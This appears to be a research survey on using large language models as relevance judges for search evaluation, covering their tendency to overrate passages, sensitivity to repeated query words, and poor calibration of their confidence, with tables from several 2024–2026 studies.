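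Fernandes and Pereira tested a different kind of model, Jev, on the same collection and three others in Portuguese. Jev, which the company TypeSafe AI introduced in September 2026, takes a question with a fixed set of answers and returns a choice with probabilities instead of writing text. On two collections with expert labels, the court's regulations and a set of bills from the Chamber of Deputies, its labels gave taus of 0.90 to 0.93 for nDCG@10 and mean reciprocal rank. Those values meet Voorhees's threshold, though again with only 15 or 16 systems.

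Jev matched the reference grade for 53% to 65% of the pairs, depending on the collection. Weighted kappa was highest, at 0.82 and 0.68, on the two collections where an LLM wrote the reference labels, which an expert then reviewed in one case. It was 0.65 and 0.52 on the two collections that experts labelled.

*It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve* (2026) tests systems that match images with captions. One of its judges is OpenAI's o3, a 2025 reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. The paper describes o3 as close to an additional annotator but not interchangeable with one, and keeps the human labels as the reference in its main experiments. On a second collection, an expert judged 83% of the matches that o3 accepted to be correct, but o3 missed about a third of those that the expert accepted. It tended to be too strict, as GPT-3.5 was on web passages in 2023.

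## Overrating, or grades higher than people give

LLM judges often give higher grades than human assessors. At TREC 2024, UMBRELA with GPT-4o gave its top grade to hundreds of passages that the assessors had graded lower. But this varies a lot with the model, the prompt and the collection, and some judges are too strict.

### Overrating, random error and overconfidence

A judge can have a high overrate ratio, the share of labels above the human grade, without being generous. Assessors gave 56% of the passages in the 2019 Deep Learning collection a grade of 0, the lowest, so any mistake on those passages must be upward. A program that picked among the four grades with equal probability would overrate about 55% of the 2019 passages and underrate about 20%, with a mean bias (the average difference from the human grades) of 0.71. If it picked grades at random in the assessors' proportions, it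 would overrate 31% and underrate 31%, with a mean bias of zero.

A judge can overrate without being overconfident. Suppose an assessor gave a passage a 1 and a judge gives it a 2, with probabilities of 0.52 for the 2 and 0.48 for the 1. The judge has overrated the passage with hardly any confidence. Yu and colleagues found overrating together with high confidence in the models they tested, but correcting one wouldn't necessarily correct the other.

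### Four small open models

Yu and colleagues had their four models grade the passages of the 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning Tracks, once with a yes-or-no label and once on the four-grade scale.

| Model and year | Yes or no: too high | Yes or no: too low | Four grades: too high | Four grades: too low | Mean bias, four grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, 2019 | 38% | 4% | 62% | 8% | 0.74 |
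| Llama-3.2-3B, 2019 | 19% | 11% | 50% | 12% | 0.56 |
| Mistral-7B, 2019 | 22% | 7% | 54% | 10% | 0.56 |
| Qwen-3-8B, 2019 | 21% | 6% | 47% | 10% | 0.46 |
| Gemma-3-4B, 2020 | 45% | 2% | 67% | 5% | 0.90 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 2020 | 19% | 6% | 51% | 8% | 0.69 |
| Mistral-7B, 2020 | 22% | 4% | 55% | 7% | 0.65 |
| Qwen-3-8B, 2020 | 23% | 3% | 45% | 7% | 0.52 |

Every row has more overrating than underrating. On the four-grade scale in 2019, the models were bad at rejecting poor passages and overrated about as many as random picking would have. They seldom marked down good ones, underrating only 8% to 12% of passages, where random picking would have underrated 20%.

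The graded labels agreed poorly with the human grades. They matched on 28% to 49% of the passages, and kappa was between 0.09 and 0.24. Giving every passage a 0 would have matched 56% of the 2019 grades. Most of the errors were modest. The models rarely gave an irrelevant passage a 3 and more often gave it a 1 or a 2. The figures imply that the average overrated label was at least 1.2 to 1.5 grades too high, depending on the model and year.

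Yes-or-no labels produced less overrating and higher kappas (0.16 to 0.42), and Yu and colleagues suggest that LLM judges may suit this coarser task better. Part of the drop in overrating is automatic, because two labels leave fewer ways to be wrong. Assigning labels by coin toss would overrate 37% of the 2019 passages. Three of the models overrated far fewer, but Gemma overrated 38%.

Yu and colleagues also collapsed the four grades into two and found less overrating than when they asked for a yes or no directly. A likely reason is that the yes-or-no scale has no separate grade for passages that are on topic but don't answer the query. A judge limited to "relevant" and "non-relevant" may well call these passages relevant, as most people would in ordinary English. On this evidence, a researcher who needs yes-or-no labels should ask for grades and then collapse them into two.

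### Preferences between two passages

In the pairwise test, the models saw each pair of passages in both orders. They picked the better passage both times for 50% to 61% of the pairs, and the worse one both times for 4% to 10%. The other 30% to 45% were ties, meaning the two answers contradicted each other. (The published tie rate for Llama in 2020 is 23.78%, but the other figures in that row imply 29.8%.) Qwen had the most ties and the fewest wrong choices in both years.

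When a model chose consistently, it was right 85% to 93% of the time. Random picking would have produced 50% ties and 25% wrong choices. Ties were most common between the best passages and acceptable ones, but the models also tied in nearly a third of the pairs of a best passage and an unacceptable one.

These ties show only that the order of the passages decided the model's answer. Yu and colleagues interpret them as overrating, because the model treats a poor passage as the equal of a good one, but the result would look the same if the model rated the good passage too low. The pairwise results are better evidence that small models have trouble telling passages apart, which may itself lead to overrating. If a judge gives middle grades when it can't tell how relevant a passage is, most of its errors will be upward, because most passages belong at the bottom of the scale.

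### Newer models on Portuguese documents

Fernandes and colleagues found overrating in newer models too. Their auditors gave the grade "irrelevant" to 57% to 67% of the documents they judged, and every model gave it less often. The table shows how many of the 812 query-document pairs received each grade, and each model's mean error against the auditors' average grade on the scale from 0 to 2.

| Judge | Irrelevant | Partially relevant | Relevant | Mean error |
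|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors' average, rounded | 513 | 145 | 154 | |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, grade only | 420 | 237 | 155 | +0.08 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, rationale first | 397 | 208 | 207 | +0.18 |
| GPT-5 mini, grade only | 215 | 332 | 265 | +0.47 |
| GPT-5 mini, rationale first | 216 | 345 | 251 | +0.45 |
| Sabiazinho-4, grade only | 290 | 184 | 338 | +0.47 |
| Sabiazinho-4, rationale first | 209 | 306 | 297 | +0.52 |

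Asking for a rationale made DeepSeek and Sabiazinho slightly more generous and GPT-5 mini very slightly less so.

The auditors agreed unanimously that 360 of the pairs were irrelevant, but GPT-5 mini accepted nearly half of those as at least partially relevant, and DeepSeek accepted about a quarter. One assessor grading too low by mistake can't explain this. A difference in what the auditors and models read might explain some of it. The auditors saw a title and summary and could open the full document, while the models received the document's text. A model could have found a passing mention of the topic that no auditor saw.

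### Passages that repeat the query

In *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, Alaofi, Thomas and colleagues (2024) report that LLM judges often labelled passages relevant when they contained all the words of a query but didn't answer it. For a query about the role of a business architect, GPT-4 accepted a passage of questions and headings, such as "What does a business architect do?", with no answers.

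Alaofi and colleagues compared nine models' labels with NIST's for 4,222 passages from the 2021 and 2022 Deep Learning Tracks. For every model, the passages it wrongly accepted contained more of the query's words on average than those it correctly rejected (81% versus 71% for GPT-4o). This might only mean that passages on the right topic are harder to judge, so they also made nonsense passages from 100 random words and inserted the query at a random point. With a short prompt that asked only for a grade, GPT-4 gave about 26% of these passages a 3.

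The models varied widely. GPT-4o had an average error of 0.00 on the nonsense. Alaofi and colleagues also inserted the query into real passages that both the model and NIST had rejected. GPT-4o's average grade rose only to 0.16, while the average grade from Command-R, a smaller Cohere model, rose to 1.39. They add that matching words also influence human judges.

Yu and colleagues then tried to separate the effect of a query's words from the effect of its meaning. They started with passages that the assessor and the model had both rejected, and added one sentence to the beginning of each. For the query *do goldfish grow*, they used three versions of this sentence.

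| Type of sentence | Goldfish example |
|---|---|
| Answers the query without using its words | "These orange cyprinids continue to increase in size throughout their lifespan", given suitable conditions |
| Uses the words without answering | A statement that the terms *goldfish* and *grow* appear together as an example of word grouping |
| Repeats the query | "do goldfish grow" |

Repeating the query had the strongest effect. Gemma gave a 3 to most passages that began with the query, although nothing else in them had changed. Mistral and Qwen were affected less. The sentence about word grouping also raised grades. It affected Gemma about as much as a real answer did, while Qwen still mostly gave 0.

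When the added sentence did answer the query, most models gave the passage a 1 or a 2 and rarely a 3. Under NIST's definitions, a passage with an answer among unrelated material deserves a 2, and only a passage devoted to the query deserves a 3, so the models that gave a 2 were right. Yu and colleagues instead see these grades as a failure to recognize relevance without matching words. The more serious problem is that Gemma graded a bare repetition of the query higher than an answer to it.

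These experiments show that query words can cause overrating in some models, but not how much of the overrating on ordinary passages they cause, since few web pages begin by repeating a query for no reason.

Yu and colleagues also tested whether style and length affect the grade. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite passages in the active voice, in the passive voice, as summaries and in expanded form, and the four models graded the rewrites. The active and passive versions had nearly identical effects. All four models gave the summaries lower grades. Expansion raised the grades of passages that had started low, but could lower the grades of those that had started high.

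The result for expanded passages is hard to interpret because Yu and colleagues chose the passages by the model's original grade. A passage that started at 0 can only stay there or rise, and one that started at 3 can only stay there or fall, so almost any rewriting would produce some of this pattern. The effect of summaries is more convincing evidence that the models mark short passages down. But a summary can lose the detail that answered the query, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which wrote the summaries, also checked whether they kept the meaning.

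### Higher scores and missing human labels

Overrating can raise the scores of search systems considerably. *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (Nelson, Bhathena and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4.1 to grade the top 100 results of 11 retrieval systems on four benchmarks, then compared the systems' scores based on those grades with their scores based on the published human labels.

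| Benchmark | Human labels per query | Average change in nDCG@10 | Range across systems | Tau for nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiQA (financial questions) | 2.6 | +51% | +29% to +74% | 0.78 |
| FinRAGBench-V (financial documents) | 1.1 | +43% | +29% to +76% | 0.78 |
| Natural Questions | 1.0 | +17% | +2% to +46% | 0.82 |
| TREC-COVID (biomedical papers) | 1,327 | +0.1% | −18% to +9% | 0.56 |

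Some of these increases are probably corrections. Suppose a system's top three passages answer a query equally well, but the human labels include only the third. An evaluation that treats the other two as irrelevant gives the system an nDCG of 1/log₂(4), or 0.5. If an LLM judge gives all three the same grade, the score correctly rises to 1.0. If the first two passages don't answer the query, the same rise is an error, and the two cases can't be distinguished from the scores alone.

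Nelson and colleagues attribute the increases to these missing labels, and the large gap between TREC-COVID and the other benchmarks supports this explanation. But the number of labels doesn't fully explain the increases, because Natural Questions has the fewest labels per query, yet its increase is much smaller than FiQA's.

GPT-4.1's labels may have been inaccurate on TREC-COVID even though the average there was 0.1%. Generous grades raise both a system's total and the ideal total that nDCG divides it by, so they may leave the score unchanged. TREC-COVID also had the lowest tau, because GPT-4.1's labels raised some systems' scores and lowered others'.

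Nelson and colleagues call the bias approximately uniform across systems, but the increases varied considerably on FiQA, where BM25's score rose by 74% and that of one system based on Cohere's embeddings by 29%. BM25, which relies on shared words, had the largest increase on both FiQA and Natural Questions, as one would expect if GPT-4.1 gave too much credit for shared words. The human labels might also have missed more of BM25's good results, and the same gain is a larger percentage when the original score is low.

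*Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (2026) tries to separate the effect of missing labels from that of a lenient judge, using conversations in which a system retrieves documents before each answer. It examines searches that count as failures because no retrieved document is labeled relevant. Phi-4, a Microsoft model, judged the documents sufficient in 28% of these cases for a BM25 system and 72% for a stronger hybrid system. To measure phi-4's leniency, the study gave it documents retrieved for other conversations on the same general subject. Correcting for how often it wrongly accepted them lowered the figures only to 25% and 70%.

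This correction can't detect leniency towards documents that address the right question but don't answer it. The study therefore had a small model, Qwen3-4B, answer questions from the documents that phi-4 had accepted. For three of the systems, phi-4 graded 62% to 67% of these answers as correct. Some of the documents were also near copies of documents labelled relevant, so their relevance is hard to dispute.

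Every passage in Yu and colleagues' comparison had a human grade, so missing labels don't explain the overrating they found. Missing labels matter when a researcher compares a judge's scores with scores based on sparse human labels and attributes the whole difference to judge error.

### Judges that match people or are too strict

The results of Alaofi and colleagues include an exception to their finding. With the short prompt, GPT-4o judged 32% of the passages relevant, compared with 33% for NIST's assessors.

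| Model | Short prompt | Prompt asking for an explanation | Prompt about usefulness for a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32% | 38% | 41% |
| GPT-4 | 53% | 31% | 57% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 61% | 50% | 71% |
| Llama 3 70B | 63% | 59% | 67% |
| Command-R+ | 84% | 70% | 78% |

GPT-4 went from accepting far too many passages to accepting slightly too few when the prompt changed, so overrating probably isn't a fixed property of the model. Asking for an explanation made four of the models stricter but GPT-4o more lenient, so it isn't a reliable fix.

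In *LLMs as Assessors*, Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026) tested three models on Wikipedia articles, and the main problem for two of them was that they were too strict. The articles came from INEX, an evaluation series whose assessors had highlighted all the useful text in each one. The models received the query with a fuller description of the information need and decided whether the whole article was relevant. In the table, the first figure in each cell is for the 2009 collection and the second is for 2010. The ranks come from a list that combined all the submitted runs.

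| Model | Relevant articles accepted | Non-relevant articles accepted, ranks 1–100 | Non-relevant articles accepted, ranks 700–800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90%, 94% | 70%, 70% | 52%, 54% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 61%, 72% | 22%, 20% | 12%, 11% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57%, 64% | 19%, 17% | 10%, 10% |

Llama accepted most of the non-relevant articles even far down the list. The two OpenAI models rejected between 28% and 43% of the relevant ones. GPT-4o-mini was the strictest, but it is older than GPT-4.1-mini, so these results don't show judges becoming stricter with each generation.

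Some of the strictness may come from the INEX rule that one useful paragraph makes a long article relevant. A model could miss that paragraph or decide that the article as a whole is about something else. The same judge might look generous under a different rule.

Saha and colleagues also question whether query words cause false positives. They measured word overlap with BM25 and compared it with Llama's probability that an article was relevant. Across the non-relevant articles at ranks 1 to 100, the correlation was weak, with a Spearman coefficient (which, like tau, compares two rankings) of 0.26 for 2009 and 0.28 for 2010. They present this as contrary to Alaofi and colleagues. But most articles that search systems rank in the top 100 already share many words with the query, and the remaining differences may be too small to affect the judge much. Alaofi and colleagues and Yu and colleagues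 added query words and found that grades rose, which is stronger evidence that the words raise grades. Still, the INEX result suggests that Llama accepted many articles for reasons other than word overlap.

The same model can err in different directions on different collections. The confusion matrices that Fernandes and Pereira published for Jev imply the following rates.

| Collection | Source of reference labels | Overrated | Underrated |
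|---|---|---|---|
| Court regulations | Experts | 35% | 10% |
| Bills | Experts | 15% | 20% |
| Web passages | LLM | 35% | 12% |
| Court decisions | LLM, with expert review | 15% | 21% |

The distribution of the experts' labels probably explains part of the reversal between the two collections they labelled. Experts gave 63% of the pairs in the regulations the lowest grade and 19% the highest. For the bills, the shares were 49% and 34%, so Jev could overrate a smaller share of the pairs and underrate a larger share.

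*Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) tests a method in which a language model writes programs that look for particular evidence in a passage. These programs were clearly too strict on the 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning Tracks, where they gave a 0 to more than a quarter of the passages that NIST had graded 3, mostly on a few topics. When the model saw some human labels while writing the programs, that share fell below 9%. A conventional LLM judge using Anthropic's Sonnet was off by at least two grades, in either direction, on no more than 7.7% of the 2022 passages it labelled.

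### Why judges might be generous

One proposed explanation is that models learn to agree too readily, because companies train chatbots partly on human ratings of their answers and people may prefer answers that agree with them. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) found what they call "agreeableness bias" in 14 models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged feedback that LLMs had written on 366 faulty student programs. Most of them accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Their overall accuracy still looked high because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid.

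The name describes the pattern but doesn't establish its cause. Testing the explanation would require comparing the same model before and after training on human ratings. Jain and colleagues compared finished models, which differ in many other ways. Their task also differs from relevance judging, since feedback on a program contains a claim that a judge can agree with, while most web passages contain no claim to be relevant.

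Other evidence on agreeableness is mixed. *Judging the Judges* (2024) estimated that when GPT-4 isn't applying the right criteria, it marks an answer correct 69% of the time, compared with 99% for Llama-2-70B and only 19% for JudgeLM-7B. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), models that answered yes-or-no questions in English leaned towards "no", whether or not "no" meant agreement. The strictness of GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini on the INEX articles is also some evidence against a general habit of agreeing.

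Two more ordinary causes have better evidence. First, a judge may set a different threshold for relevance than the assessors do, for instance by accepting passages that are only on the topic. The effect of the prompt on GPT-4 and the large number of small errors both suggest this. Second, a judge may be unable to tell an answer from a passage that merely resembles one, as the planted query words and the pairwise ties suggest.

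A stricter prompt or threshold can help with the first cause, but if the second is also present, the judge will also reject more relevant documents. GPT-4 became stricter when Alaofi and colleagues asked it for an explanation. The share of its "relevant" labels that were correct rose from 56% to 68%, and overall accuracy rose from 73% to 78%, but the share of its "non-relevant" labels that were correct fell from 92% to 82%. In the programming study by Jain and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best at rejecting invalid feedback (53.5%) but the worst at accepting valid feedback (83.8%).

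## Overconfidence in the judge's own answers

Generous labels would do less harm if an LLM judge were less confident about the labels it got wrong, because people could then check only the doubtful ones. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that researchers who use LLM judges often assume, without checking, that confidence matches accuracy. This assumption is usually false for relevance judgments, though some models' confidence still helps identify which labels are wrong.

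### Obtaining a judge's confidence

The cheapest method uses token probabilities. If the only allowed answers are A and B, and the model gives them raw scores (called logits) of l_A and l_B, then

p(A) = exp(l_A) / (exp(l_A) + exp(l_B))

and the confidence is p(A) or p(B), whichever is larger. Logits of 4 and 1, for example, give a confidence of 0.95. With four grades, the sum has four terms instead of two. Many commercial services don't reveal these probabilities. The method also suits reasoning models poorly, because the text a model has just written may already have settled the grade it is about to print.

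Another method is to ask the model for a number, usually from 0 to 100. This works with any model, but the numbers tend to cluster on a few values. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) reduces this clustering by weighting the possible numbers by their token probabilities. If a model would write 90 with probability 0.6 and 80 with probability 0.4, its confidence becomes 86. *Asking Is Not Enough* (Kim and Kang, 2026) points out that the wording and format of the request also matter.

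Researchers can also ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the model's output, and use the share of answers that agree as the confidence. If nine answers out of ten are "relevant", the confidence is 0.9. This takes ten times as much computation, and a model that makes the same mistake every time will look certain. Zhuang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Ranking*, sent Jev the same requests for 300 query-passage pairs three more times, and its probabilities moved by only 0.010 on average. Changing the question slightly can reveal more than repeating it. In pairwise judging, the simplest change is to swap the two passages.

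### Calibration and discrimination

A judge is calibrated if, among all the labels to which it gives confidence p, a share p is correct. Real confidence values are too scattered to check one at a time, so researchers sort the labels into bins, typically ten bins of equal width, and compute the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here n_b is the number of labels in bin b, N is the total number of labels, acc(b) is the share of labels in the bin that are correct, and conf(b) is the average confidence of all labels in the bin. Suppose a judge labels 100 passages as follows.

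| Bin | Labels | Average confidence | Correct | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 60 | 0.95 | 42 (70%) | 0.25 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 40 | 0.75 | 24 (60%) | 0.15 |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.21. Because the formula ignores the sign of each difference, an underconfident judge could also have an ECE of 0.21. The ECE also depends on where the bins begin and end. Some researchers prefer the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the confidence and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. It needs no bins, but it combines calibration and how well the judge's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones in one number.

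That second ability is called discrimination. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct label has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means that confidence is no better than chance at distinguishing correct labels from wrong ones, and 1 means that it separates them perfectly.

A judge can have either ability without the other. Suppose two judges each get 66 out of 100 labels right. The first gives every label a confidence of 0.66, so its ECE is 0 and its AUROC is 0.5. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help decide which labels to check. The second gives 0.99 to every correct label and 0.98 to every wrong one. Its ECE is 0.33, but its AUROC is 1, so sending every label below 0.985 to a human assessor would catch all the mistakes.

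Rescaling the scores could fix the second judge but not the first. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) note that a strictly increasing adjustment of the scores cannot change AUROC, because it preserves their order.

### Token probabilities on right and wrong labels

Yu and colleagues recorded the token probability of every grade from four small open models. They then reduced both the model and human grades to relevant or non-relevant, and averaged the confidence separately for right and wrong labels. The last two columns below follow from their published rates of overrating and underrating.

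| Model and year | "Relevant", right | "Relevant", wrong | "Non-relevant", right | "Non-relevant", wrong | Exact grade correct | Confidence minus accuracy, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, 2019 | 0.987 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.977 | 30% | 0.68 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 2019 | 0.902 | 0.881 | 0.958 | 0.914 | 38% | 0.50 |
| Mistral-7B, 2019 | 0.939 | 0.932 | 0.951 | 0.904 | 35% | 0.55 |
| Qwen-3-8B, 2019 | 0.977 | 0.976 | 0.991 | 0.986 | 43% | 0.55 |
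| Gemma-3-4B, 2020 | 0.983 | 0.979 | 0.986 | 0.981 | 28% | 0.70 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 2020 | 0.908 | 0.870 | 0.920 | 0.871 | 41% | 0.46 |
| Mistral-7B, 2020 | 0.941 | 0.925 | 0.937 | 0.910 | 37% | 0.54 |
| Qwen-3-8B, 2020 | 0.977 | 0.974 | 0.986 | 0.968 | 49% | 0.48 |

Qwen had the most accurate grades of the four models, but in 2019, 57.3% of them differed from the human ones, so its accuracy was 42.7%. Its average confidence over all passages was at least 0.976, because it can't be lower than the lowest of the four group averages. Its average confidence therefore exceeded its accuracy by at least 0.976 − 0.427, or about 0.55. The ECE can't be smaller than this, whatever the bins, because the absolute differences within bins always average at least as much as the overall difference.

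The models were also bad at lowering their confidence when they were wrong. When Qwen called a 2019 passage relevant, its average confidence was 0.977 if it was right and 0.976 if it was wrong. Gemma was slightly more confident when it was wrong. Yu and colleagues conclude that confidence isn't a useful signal of whether a judgment is reliable.

The published results are very strong evidence that the judges are poorly calibrated, but weaker evidence of poor discrimination than they seem. Collapsing the grades counts many mistakes as correct, since a judge that gives a 1 to a passage that deserved a 0 has still called it "non-relevant". Averages close to 1 can also hide a useful difference, as with the invented judge that gave 0.99 and 0.98. When Llama called a 2020 passage relevant, its average doubt (1 minus confidence) was about 40% higher if it was wrong (0.130) than if it was right (0.092).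 AUROC would measure how much such differences help, but the published results are only averages.

The pairwise test gave similar averages. When a model picked the same passage in both orders, its average confidence was 0.974 to 0.989 if the choice was right and 0.946 to 0.981 if it was wrong.

The pairs on which a model contradicted itself are stronger evidence of overconfidence. In about 75% of them, its confidence was above 0.95 in both passage orders. If one passage is better, exactly one of the two contradictory answers is correct, so accuracy on these pairs is 50% by definition. We can therefore tell without human labels that confidence above 0.95 is too high for these pairs.

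Swapping the passages identifies reliable answers much better than the token probability does. Qwen gave the same answer in both orders for 55% of the 2019 pairs, and 93% of those answers were right. On the other 45%, an answer from either order had a 50% chance of being right. A researcher who asked in only one order would have got about 73% right, with no good way to tell the two groups apart. Averaging the probabilities over both orders also helps separate them, because contradictory answers pull the average towards 0.50. If a judge prefers A with probability 0.97 in one order and B with probability 0.97 in the other, its average probability for A is (0.97 + 0.03)/2, or 0.50.

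### The probability that a passage is relevant

Some systems return the probability that a passage is relevant, which is different from confidence in a label. If a judge gives a passage a 0.1 probability of relevance and labels it non-relevant, its confidence in that label is 0.9.

Zhuang and colleagues tested these probabilities on the 2019 to 2021 Deep Learning Tracks. They compared Jev, whose vendor promises calibrated probabilities, with two open-weight models of the same type, the older language model FLAN-UL2, and three cross-encoders (ranking models that read a query and a passage together). For every model except the cross-encoders, they supplied NIST's definitions of the four grades and added the probabilities for grades 2 and 3 to get the probability of relevance.

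None of the models was calibrated. Of the 2021 passages that Jev gave a probability above 0.9, assessors had judged only 66% relevant. This is another form of overrating, since Jev's probabilities implied far more relevant passages than the assessors accepted. But Zhuang and colleagues found that most of the error was in the scale of the numbers and that Jev ranked relevant passages above non-relevant ones fairly well. Jev is therefore more like the judge that gave 0.99 and 0.98 than the one that always gave 0.66.

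*PRECISE* (2026) describes the calibration of Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, as excellent because nearly all relevant items scored at least 0.5 and most irrelevant ones scored 0.4 or less. These scores show that the model separates relevant from irrelevant items well, but a judge can do that without being well calibrated. A judge that gave 0.8 to every relevant item and 0.4 to every irrelevant one would pass the same test with no mistakes, yet it would be badly calibrated, since 100% of the items at 0.8 and none of those at 0.4 would be relevant.

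### Stated confidence and eleven personalities

In *Judging with Personality and Confidence*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B and DeepSeek-v3 to state their confidence in relevance labels. The passages came from the 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning Tracks and from LLMJudge, a collection for testing LLM judges. In each collection, they selected 21 to 25 queries with a reasonable spread of grades, which left 4,141 to 6,169 passages.

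Each model graded a passage from 0 to 3. A second prompt then gave the model its own grade and asked it to rate, from 0 to 100, how confident it was that the grade was correct.

The experiment also tested whether a simulated personality changes the answers. Psychologists often describe personality by five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Chen and colleagues had a model list keywords for high and low levels of each trait and turn them into instructions, which made ten personalities. An eleventh condition had no personality instruction. The low-conscientiousness prompt describes someone who dislikes schedules, often forgets tasks and speaks in a relaxed tone.

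Three models judged with both the UMBRELA prompt and a shorter one, while GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B used only the shorter one. That makes eight combinations of model and prompt, and 24 cases across the three collections.

To score the stated confidence, Chen and colleagues used three measures that Tetsuya Sakai, one of the authors, had proposed in 2024:

RO = 1 − (average confidence on wrong labels)

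RU = average confidence on right labels

HMR = 2 × RO × RU / (RO + RU)

RO is higher when a judge is less confident in its wrong labels, and RU is higher when it is more confident in its right ones. HMR is their harmonic mean, which stays low unless both are fairly high. RO is set to 1 if there are no wrong labels, RU to 1 if there are no right ones, and HMR to 0 if both RO and RU are 0. Here is an example with four judgments.

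| Passage | Human grade | Judge's grade | Confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.90 | Right |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 | Right |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.80 | Wrong |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 0.60 | Wrong |

RO = 1 − (0.80 + 0.60)/2 = 0.30

RU = (0.90 + 0.70)/2 = 0.80

HMR = 2 × 0.30 × 0.80 / 1.10 = 0.44

A judge that always gives its confidence as "50" has an HMR of 0.50 however many labels it gets right, which is higher than any of the five models scored without a personality prompt. This is because a judge that gives every label the same confidence c has an RO of 1 − c and an RU of c, so its HMR is 2c(1 − c), which is highest at c = 0.5.

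| Model, no personality | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | HMR | Kappa with human grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.93 to 0.97 | 0.83 to 0.89 | 0.20 to 0.29 | 0.25 to 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 0.92 to 0.98 | 0.86 to 0.92 | 0.14 to 0.25 | 0.23 to 0.31 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.92 to 0.95 | 0.73 to 0.80 | 0.33 to 0.42 | 0.16 to 0.23 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.87 to 0.95 | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.29 to 0.38 | 0.24 to 0.31 |
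| Llama-3-8B | 0.28 to 0.52 | 0.54 to 0.67 | 0.32 to 0.46 | 0.06 to 0.16 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the larger models were more overconfident. These models did state higher confidence when wrong, but overconfidence usually means that a model's confidence exceeds its accuracy, and the larger models' labels mostly agreed better with the human ones. Without each model's accuracy, it is impossible to say which had the largest gap between the two.

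Chen and colleagues describe Llama-3-8B as better at expressing uncertainty but underconfident when right. It is the strangest of the models because its confidence was lower on right labels than on wrong ones in all six of its cases without a personality prompt. On the 2020 passages with the UMBRELA prompt, its confidence averaged 0.28 when it was right and 0.65 when it was wrong. This may be because the model reported relevance instead of confidence. Most passages in these collections are irrelevant, so many of its correct grades would have been zeros, and it may have given those a low confidence score.

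The low-conscientiousness prompt improved both RO and HMR in all 24 cases. With GPT-4o on the 2020 passages, it lowered average confidence from 0.885 to 0.800 on wrong labels but only from 0.974 to 0.953 on right ones. For most of these models, HMR rises even when confidence falls equally on all labels, so the difference between confidence on right and wrong labels (RO + RU − 1) is a better test. That difference grew in 21 of the 24 cases, though usually by only a few hundredths.

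Nobody knows why the prompt works. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model playing a careless person is less likely to defend its judgments, but they didn't test this. The prompt also changed the labels, so the confidence scores with and without it aren't for the same answers. With Llama-3-8B and the shorter prompt, kappa on the 2020 passages fell from 0.06 to zero while HMR rose from 0.36 to 0.49.

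A different personality prompt, low agreeableness, gave the best labels. It tells the model to be sceptical and blunt, and it raised kappa in all 24 cases, by up to 0.05. A researcher would therefore have to choose between better labels and better confidence, or combine several personalities.

### Why confidence can still help

Chen and colleagues used all the personalities together on 4,304 passages from the 2021 track. Each passage had eleven grades and eleven confidence scores from one model. They trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to predict the human grade from these 22 numbers. They trained it on 10% of the passages, used it to predict the grades of the rest, and repeated this with 50 random splits. Then they removed the confidence scores and trained it again.

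| Judge and prompt | Kappa with confidence | Kappa without confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, UMBRELA prompt | 0.371 | 0.347 |
| GPT-4o-mini, short prompt | 0.364 | 0.321 |
| Llama-3-8B, UMBRELA prompt | 0.262 | 0.246 |
| Llama-3-8B, short prompt | 0.267 | 0.224 |
| DeepSeek-v3, UMBRELA prompt | 0.372 | 0.364 |
| DeepSeek-v3, short prompt | 0.376 | 0.363 |

Removing confidence made the predictions worse every time. The losses were small for DeepSeek, about as large as the normal variation between splits, but substantial for the two smaller models with the short prompt.

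This seems to contradict Yu and colleagues' conclusion that confidence is no guide to reliability. The results differ partly because Yu and colleagues studied token probabilities in different models, while the random forest used stated numbers. They also asked whether a researcher could trust a high number on its own, whereas the random forest learned from human labels what the numbers meant.

A program trained on human labels can use confidence scores even if Llama-3-8B usually reports higher confidence when it is wrong, because the program can learn to treat high confidence as a sign of error. It can also learn that a confidence of 90 means something different with a grade of 0 than with a grade of 2, or that a passage is doubtful when confidence is high under one personality but not another. A researcher who has only the raw number and no human labels can't make these adjustments.

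The experiment probably overstates the method's performance somewhat. Its random splits sampled passages from each grade, so passages for the same query could be in both the training and test sets, which would make the test easier than one on new queries.

### LLM judges of other tasks

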